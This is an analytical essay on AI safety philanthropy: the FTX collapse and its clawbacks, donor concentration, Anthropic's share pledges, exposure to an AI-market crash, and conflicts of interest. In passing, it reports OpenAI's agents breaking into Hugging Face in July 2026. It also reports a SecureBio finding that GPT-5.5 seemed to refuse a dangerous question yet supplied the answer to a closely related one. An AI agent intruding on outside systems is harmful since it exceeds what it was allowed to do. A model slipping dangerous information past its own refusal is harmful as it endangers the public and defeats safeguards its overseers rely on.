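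Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities, had much more to repay. It housed many of effective altruism's best-known projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose Long-Term Future Fund paid for many people's first work in AI safety. In late 2023 the charities settled with the estate for $26,786,503, the same amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. They promised in *EV updates* that no new donations would go towards the settlement, because the settlement money had either come from FTX or was being used with the original donor's agreement.

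Habryka later questioned the total in *habryka's quick takes* because Britain's charity regulator recorded a repayment of only $4,246,503. The two figures are probably compatible, since Effective Ventures gave a combined total for the British and American charities, and subtracting the British payment leaves exactly $22,540,000 for the American one.

A law firm hired by Effective Ventures interviewed dozens of people and found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. The charities chose not to publish the firm's full report. They also decided to turn their projects into independent organisations over the next year or two. The settlement had shown that a claim against the parent charity could threaten projects that had never received FTX money.

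The $26.8 million settlement supplied less than 0.2% of the at least $14.7 billion that FTX's estate expected to distribute. But the estate's managers had a duty to FTX's creditors, and they had no reason to let a charity keep money that they could recover at a reasonable cost.

Some settlements were for less than the full amount. GiveWell, the charity evaluator, received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity, the New Venture Fund, and passed it on to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that the two organisations each repay half, less costs. GiveWell paid its share, $625,000, from unrestricted funds in May 2024. In return, the estate agreed not to pursue the charities that had received the money. GiveWell could protect its grantees this way because it had reserves it was free to use.

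### Disputes and small grants

The Center for AI Safety did not settle as quickly. The estate said that FTX had sent the centre at least $6.5 million between May and September 2022, and wanted to know what had happened to the money. According to the filing quoted in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), the two sides spoke by phone in August 2023 and exchanged emails in October, but the centre refused to account for the money voluntarily. On 25 October the estate asked the court for a subpoena (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information*, 2023).

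The estate had asked for documents but not yet for repayment, and a subpoena request is not evidence that the centre had misused anything. The payment dates mattered to both sides because the estate could seek to recover payments made after 13 August under the 90-day rule, but would have had to rely on the longer period for earlier ones. It is not clear how the inquiry ended.

Returning a grant was usually easier for universities, which could afford it and had reputations to protect. The University of Toronto prepared to repay nearly $500,000 in full, but Western University and the University of Ottawa would not say what they planned to do, according to The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*. Stanford decided to return its gifts from FTX and related companies, which the estate put at about $5.5 million. A Stanford spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that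 most of that money was for work on pandemics.

Individual grantees had little idea what to expect. In February 2023 FTX's managers asked people who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month, and warned that they might sue. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Reuters that about a dozen people with grants of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him. None had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait. Waiting was legally sensible, but it could mean leaving a salary unspent for two years in case it had to be returned.

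The estate had little reason to pursue the smallest grants. The 119 grants under $50,000 in June averaged about $17,000, and a contested lawsuit could easily cost more. In its settlement with the American half of Effective Ventures, the estate acknowledged that it would be uneconomical to sue many of the smaller recipients the charity had passed FTX money to.

The FTX estate did not always accept money when grantees offered to return it. Elizabeth, a freelance researcher, had received two regrants worth $33,000 in the summer of 2022, outside the 90-day clawback period but within the two-year one. She had spent about 80% when FTX collapsed. She writes in Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* that she emailed the estate for months about returning the rest, but got no answer. She decided to give the money to a food charity instead, because she thought funding another project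 FTX would have liked would reward the theft.

Her distinction between spent and unspent money is reasonable for individuals. She had spent the 80% on her own salary and on researchers she was trying out, so repaying it would have meant giving up pay for work she had already done and covering the researchers' pay herself. The distinction is weaker for a charity with reserves, which can repay a grant without anyone losing wages they have already earned.

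By then she no longer had any legal obligation. The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, until November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that a letter demanding money did not extend this deadline. Grantees remained at risk only if the estate had already filed a complaint against them or they had signed an agreement giving it more time. In June 2026, the trust handling the remaining claims in the bankruptcy was still working through disputes (Sullivan 2026, *FTX Trust Cleared For $600M Disputed Claim Fund Reduction*).

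### Lightcone's spent grants

Lightcone Infrastructure was one of the organisations the estate took to court. According to the cryptocurrency news site Protos, the estate demanded about $5 million, which it claimed had helped pay for a former hotel in Berkeley that Lightcone had turned into a conference venue. The estate also said that Lightcone and its parent charity had ignored several attempts to contact them.

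Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, disputed this account. He put the FTX grants at about $4 million and said they had gone mostly towards shared offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, as FTX had intended. Lightcone had spent or committed almost all of the money before the collapse. He said it had offered the estate a large part of its remaining assets, between $700,000 and $900,000, but the estate had refused without a counter-offer.

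ARC could return its grant because it still had the money. Lightcone had no money left by early 2023 and would have had to raise more to repay its grant. Habryka asked its two largest funders to help pay for a settlement. Open Philanthropy declined to give anything for that purpose, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's costs that year. Their reluctance is understandable, since a grant for repayment would have gone to FTX's creditors rather than to new work. Lightcone eventually settled with the estate, but until then potential donors had to consider that some of their money might go to the estate too.

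## How the field absorbed the loss, and how exposed it is now

Grantees who had lost their Future Fund money needed a replacement within weeks, long before a court could deal with their claims. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy invited applications from those who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the community around those causes. The form was short, and applicants could attach the proposals they had already sent to FTX. Open Philanthropy hoped to answer within six weeks, and sooner for people who couldn't wait.

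Open Philanthropy did not promise to replace what FTX had awarded. Its staff planned to judge each project much as they would any other application, giving some weight to stability, and warned that they would probably turn many applicants down. People who had received their money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors could also apply. Open Philanthropy did not plan to insure grantees against clawbacks. Insurance might have been cheap, but it could also have attracted lawsuits, because the FTX estate would have more to gain from suing grantees if a billionaire's foundation had agreed to cover their losses.

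Open Philanthropy also slowed its giving. That month Holden Karnofsky, then one of its leaders, announced a pause on most new commitments in the areas it shared with the Future Fund, including AI safety. The pause ended in January 2023, with a higher bar for new grants.

It is unclear how much money applicants received through the call for applications, and people were still asking publicly five months later. A full rescue of the AI grantees would not have been very expensive. If the Future Fund left about $90 million unpaid, and AI's share of that matched its share of the fund's commitments, AI grantees were left without $14 million to $18 million they had been promised. Replacing all of it would have cost 30% to 40% of what Open Philanthropy gave to technical AI safety in 2023.

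Nonlinear, a small charity, also offered bridging grants of less than $10,000. The Alignment Research Center's other donors were willing to replace the grant it gave up, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave about twice as much in the first half of 2023 as it had estimated. Some people still found no new funding in time, including the doctoral student who had to leave Cambridge.

### The field before and after

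The two long-standing donors gave less after the collapse than before it. The table compares their grants in millions of dollars and leaves out 2022, when the Future Fund added between $20 million and $32 million.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient), technical AI safety | 82 | 46 | 50 | 157 |
| SFF, all grants | 19 | 33 | 41 | 35 |
| **Total** | **101** | **79** | **91** | **192** |

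Their combined giving was about a fifth lower in 2023 than in 2021, and it did not pass the 2021 level until 2025. FTX's collapse was only part of the reason. Open Philanthropy's 2021 total included some large multi-year grants, such as the five-year renewal for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Its donors also became poorer in 2022 because shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost nearly two-thirds of their value.

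Yet the field grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in September 2025, or roughly 40% a year. The later count may include organisations that the earlier one missed, so the real growth was probably slower, but only a very large error could hide a decline.

Staff numbers could rise while these grants fell because organisations don't spend a grant in the year they receive it. Redwood Research, for example, lived partly on money from 2021. Governments and AI companies were also hiring, and in the 2025 count they employed about 140 of the 620 technical staff. Their salaries don't appear in the table.

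### Why it kept growing

The Future Fund had existed for only nine months. Many of its AI grants paid for a few months of study or a single project, and the recipients had never expected the money to last. Most established organisations also had longer-standing donors. If Open Philanthropy and SFF gave about as much in 2022 as in 2021, the Future Fund supplied between a sixth and a quarter of the three donors' AI safety money that year. If it had run for two or three more years, its grants would have been paying many more salaries, and its failure would have done far more damage.

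The rescue mattered most in the first months, when grantees needed money for rent. After that, growing interest in AI probably mattered more. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The following year, Britain alone promised its AI taskforce several times what the Future Fund had given to AI safety. Little of that money went directly to grantees who had lost their funding, but it created jobs that some of them could apply for.

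FTX's collapse in 2022 is a poor test of how well the field can survive without a major donor, because researchers who lost grants that winter were looking for work just as governments, companies and students were becoming interested in AI safety. If FTX had failed in 2019, they would have found very few employers.

The collapse also left the field more dependent on its largest donor. Suppose three donors give $60 million, $30 million and $10 million. The second goes bankrupt, and the first replaces half of the lost money. The largest donor's share rises from 60% to 88%, and the effective number of donors falls from 2.2 to 1.3. Most of this change comes from the bankruptcy, since the largest donor's share would have been 86% without any replacement money. If the smallest donor had supplied the $15 million instead, the effective number would have been 1.7. But few small donors can more than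 double their giving at a month's notice, so the largest donor usually has to fill the gap.

A rescue like this also changes who decides what gets funded. The Future Fund's regrantors could back people its staff had never heard of. Open Philanthropy's staff then decided which of those people to support, and a project that appealed only to a regrantor with unusual tastes had lost its best advocate.

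### How patronage fails

The FTX collapse combined several problems that could also occur separately.

| What goes wrong | In 2022 | What protects a grantee |
|---|---|---|
| The donor loses money | Yes. The fortunes behind the Future Fund disappeared | Reserves and other donors |
| An estate reclaims past grants | Yes. The bankruptcy exposed two years of payments to claims | Money the grantee can afford to give back |
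| The donor changes priorities | No. Good Ventures did so in 2024 | Reserves and early notice |
| The donor's disgrace spreads | Yes, mainly to effective altruism | Supporters outside the donor's circle |
| Several donors lose money together | Partly | Donors with different kinds of wealth |

Protection against one of these risks can be useless against another. A year's reserves can carry a charity through the loss of a donor, but they also make a bankrupt donor's estate more likely to sue it. Having four donors protects a grantee fairly well if one loses interest, but much less if all four hold the same shares and the price falls.

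The damage to the field's reputation is the hardest to measure, because nobody can count any donors and officials who quietly stayed away. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says the effective altruism label has "a lot of baggage" after several blows to its reputation. Smith adds that Coefficient's ties to the movement have made it a target for people in the AI industry who think fears about safety are exaggerated. The field still recruits staff and raises money, but it may have lost some allies.

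Several donors lost money in 2022, because Meta's shares fell in the same year that FTX collapsed. But the Future Fund's donors lost nearly everything, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna could wait for Meta to recover, and its shares nearly tripled in 2023. FTX's collapse did not test the worst case, which would be a large and lasting fall in the wealth of most donors at once, including the one everybody expects to rescue the field.

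### Anthropic's shares

New wealth from AI companies could end the field's dependence on one couple. Anthropic listed its shares in late 2026 at $83 each, and they were soon trading at about $95. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the estimated value of that pledge has changed quickly:

- Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $37.8 billion after a funding round in February valued the company at $380 billion.
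- Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used the last private price before the listing, in October.
- Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, put it at $112 billion on 23 November.

The founders promised the same 80% throughout, but the pledge's value almost tripled because investors put a higher price on the company, and it could fall just as fast. The founders could also change their minds, since Anthropic describes the pledge in its filing as voluntary and revocable.

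Other employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion. Anthropic will add up to three shares for each share a long-serving employee gives, and one for each share newer staff give, which could cost it another $53 billion. These estimates come from UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a report by TechCrunch.

The company has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $80 billion, into a new Public Benefit Fund. If the share price reaches about $124.50, which is 50% above the listing price, the fund's stake will rise by two percentage points. On the current number of shares, the fund would then be worth $148 billion, up from $71 billion at the listing price.

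The founders' pledge brings the total to about $268 billion, if the employee figure does not already include the founders' shares. The thirteen funders that Manifund tracks expect to give $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. Anthropic's founders, staff and fund could match that by spending 0.7% of the total on AI safety each year.

It is still unclear how much of the money will go to AI safety. Employees and institutions that TechCrunch interviewed expected much of it to go to safety research and groups connected with effective altruism. But the Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. According to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, the fund will not pay for lobbying or political campaigns, and in October Anthropic had not yet explained how it would govern the fund. Some employees will probably put their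 shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline under American law for making grants.

Smaller pledges have gone unpaid before. Manifund notes that the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. The money doesn't seem to have arrived, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website.

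### The other donors' exposure

The OpenAI Foundation's endowment is a stake of about a quarter in OpenAI, and the foundation would have no other large asset to draw on if OpenAI's value fell sharply. By late September it had approved more than $750 million in grants across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.

Moskovitz and Tuna's direct exposure is much smaller. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and that neither they nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI. In mid-November 2025 the stake was worth an estimated $500 million, while the couple had about $11 billion of personal wealth and another $10 billion in Good Ventures. Anthropic's value has since risen several times over, but even a $2 billion stake would be less than a tenth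 of their personal and foundation wealth combined.

Jaan Tallinn led the same 2021 round, and Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation now called Macroscopic, also invested. Four sources of AI safety money that look independent in a list of funders therefore bought shares in the same company in one round. It is harder to say how much of their wealth those shares represent today.

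The OpenAI Foundation accounts for 14% of expected AI safety giving in 2026. Adding Macroscopic and Tallinn's contribution to SFF brings the share exposed to an AI crash to about 21%, although both have other investments. Including Coefficient's grants and Moskovitz's part of SFF raises it to 76%, but whether to count them depends on how one views Meta's exposure. Meta builds AI models and spends heavily on data centres, so its shares would probably fall in an AI crash, but it would still have a very profitable advertising business. The exposed share is therefore between a fifth and three-quarters, and gifts from Anthropic's staff will raise it.

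Suppose, as an illustration, that 60% of AI safety giving rises and falls with AI shares, and that these shares halve:

fall in funding = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

Giving would fall by 30%, or about $556 million of an expected $1.85 billion. That is nearly as much as all thirteen funders gave in 2025. An organisation that gets 90% of its money from exposed donors would lose 45% of its income, while one that gets 20% from them would lose 10%.

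Donors could offset some of the loss for a while. A foundation that normally spends 10% of its assets each year could keep its grants steady after its assets halved by spending 20%. Donors could also sell some of their AI shares while prices are high and put the money in other assets. Selling became much easier for Anthropic's shareholders once the company had listed.

An AI crash would be worse than the FTX collapse in one respect. Safety researchers who lose a grant have often been able to go to an AI company, but after a crash those companies would be cutting their own budgets. Researchers laid off from non-profits would be competing for jobs with people from Anthropic and OpenAI.

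The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that in a crash, money for checking AI companies would dry up just when the need for checking was growing. Whether that is right depends on the cause of the crash. The argument holds if shares fall because of a serious accident or because a company cuts corners to survive. If they fall because AI turns out to be less capable than investors had hoped, dangerous systems would probably be further away, and a few years of reduced funding would do less harm.

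Older donors are already planning around the new money. According to The Next Web, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees held about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they spent a tenth of it each year, they would give away $37 billion. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) links to her essay in explaining why Coefficient and Good Ventures are spending faster on global health. They expect much more funding from themselves and others in the coming years, so they want to save lives now while it is cheaper and help charities prepare to grow.

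That is sensible if the new donors arrive. Coefficient has committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028. If it also spends $1 billion a year on AI safety, the two causes will use $7.5 billion in three years, over a third of the $21 billion that Forbes India reported. Investment returns may replace some of that. But if AI shares crashed in 2029, the field's traditional rescuer and the new donors could both have less to spend.

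### Conflicts of interest

Many of the organisations these donors support are supposed to tell the public when an AI company is doing something dangerous. A critical report or a strict new law could lower the value of the shares that fund their salaries. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes the founders and investors speeding up the industry as the same people paying to manage its effects, and gives Moskovitz and Tallinn as examples.

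Redwood's work in 2026 shows how hard it can be for investigators to appear independent. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI asked Redwood and the evaluation group METR to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Redwood runs largely on Coefficient's money, including a grant of $36.6 million from November 2025, and Coefficient's main donors placed a stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, in a non-profit vehicle. OpenAI's critics could complain that the company chose its own investigators, while its supporters could complain that Redwood's money came from people with a reason to favour Anthropic. Neither complaint shows that the findings were wrong, but both make them easier to dismiss.

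Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and it may receive a good deal of their money. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, has faced the problem more directly. One of its divisions looks for signs of new outbreaks, and another tests whether AI models could help someone cause one. The OpenAI Foundation gave the first division $17.2 million in 2026. The foundation and OpenAI have nearly identical boards, and the second division tests OpenAI's models, among others.

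SecureBio keeps separate leaders and budgets for the two divisions, and the grant gives OpenAI no formal control over what either publishes. In April, while the application was still pending, the AI division published an assessment of GPT-5.5 in which it reported that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then supplied the information by answering a closely related one. That is good evidence that SecureBio was willing to upset a possible donor, but it is only one case. One of the people who negotiated the grant worries less about an explicit threat than about staff gradually becoming more generous to OpenAI without anyone asking them to. OpenAI also paid SecureBio's costs for the GPT-5.5 assessment, which is a closer tie than the foundation's money.

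The same person's biggest concern was that OpenAI might use the grant as political cover. A company can point to its foundation's generosity when officials ask why it hasn't done more, even if every grantee remains independent.

### Giving the shares away

Coefficient announced a partial answer in October 2026. Over the coming years it plans to invest in several for-profit companies that do safety or biosecurity work. By default it will immediately donate any shares it receives to the Against Malaria Foundation, a British charity that pays for mosquito nets, so neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will normally have a financial interest in the companies. This is meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy work credibly independent, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

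The malaria charity is a good choice because it has no role in AI policy. If one of the companies succeeds, the profit pays for mosquito nets, so Coefficient's staff can support a law that would hurt the company without reducing their own budget. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The charity warns its supporters that the gift will not produce cash for some time.

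The policy covers shares that Coefficient acquires through its investments, but not the couple's Meta shares or Moskovitz's earlier stake in Anthropic. Tuna said they moved that stake to a non-profit vehicle partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict. This stops the couple from profiting personally, but they plan to use any large return for philanthropy, so a higher share price would still give them more to donate. The new policy could have a milder version of the same problem. Coefficient has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years, and if AI shares made the charity rich, Coefficient might give it less cash and spend the difference elsewhere, which would raise doubts about whether it had really given up the profit.

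The Astralis Foundation is stricter about its own income. It accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and political parties active in AI policy. Its grantees can criticise Anthropic or OpenAI without worrying about offending a donor's employer. But the rule excludes what may soon be the largest source of money in the field, and, as Manifund lists it, would still allow donations from an outside investor with a fortune in AI shares. Astralis hopes to make $100 million in grants in 2027. If every funder adopted this rule, AI safety would avoid many conflicts of interest but go without most of the new wealth.

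It is probably better for some organisations to take AI money and others to refuse it. Organisations that investigate companies or advise governments have the strongest reasons to refuse, because their usefulness depends on people trusting them. A course that teaches students machine learning has much less to lose by accepting.

### Spreading the risk

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, said in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it supplied a large share of the money and that other donors could correct its blind spots. It admitted that it had been slow to see that better AI models made technical safety research more productive, and was glad that a smaller fund had supported such work in the meantime. It also wanted more donors for policy groups, whose influence depends partly on who pays them. For example, a conservative organisation is more persuasive when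 its donors are conservative, and one that works on European law does better when its donors are European.

Many of Coefficient's grantees want only a minority of their income to come from a single source. If an organisation will take no more than half of its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another from Good Ventures. If the cap is one-third, each outside dollar lets it accept another 50 cents. Coefficient has also sometimes offered formal one-for-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

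A cap on one donor's share of funding can also magnify the loss of other funding. Suppose an institute with a 50% cap receives $2 million from Good Ventures and $2 million from others, then loses half of the money from others. To stay within the cap, it must also give up $1 million from Good Ventures, which doubles its loss to $2 million. A sensible institute would suspend the rule in an emergency, but it would then depend more on its largest donor just when it had the least bargaining power.

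Caps usually apply to individual funders, so they don't fully limit exposure to risks that several funders share. An institute might replace some of Good Ventures' money with gifts from forty Anthropic employees. It would no longer depend on one couple's opinions, but all forty gifts could shrink at once if Anthropic's value fell. Donors with separate fortunes may also rely on the same adviser. Coefficient says it advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety, and in October it appointed a managing director, Joe Huston, to expand that service. If the new donors follow the same advice, an applicant whom Coefficient's staff dislike may be no better off.

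Reserves help whatever the cause of the shortfall, except perhaps when an estate is trying to reclaim a grant. An organisation with 12 months of spending in reserve could cover a 30% fall in income for 40 months without cutting anything. That would give it time to find new donors, or to shrink by not replacing people who leave. The reserves have to be in cash or something similarly safe. A charity that receives Anthropic shares and keeps them in the hope of a higher price exposes its savings to the same risk as its income.

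Public money is less exposed to a fall in AI shares, but governments change their minds too, and Berger says their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is also small, at about 2% of what private funders expect to give in 2026. AI companies are among its backers, so part of the fund could also shrink in an AI crash. Manifund notes that nobody has published how much each contributed.
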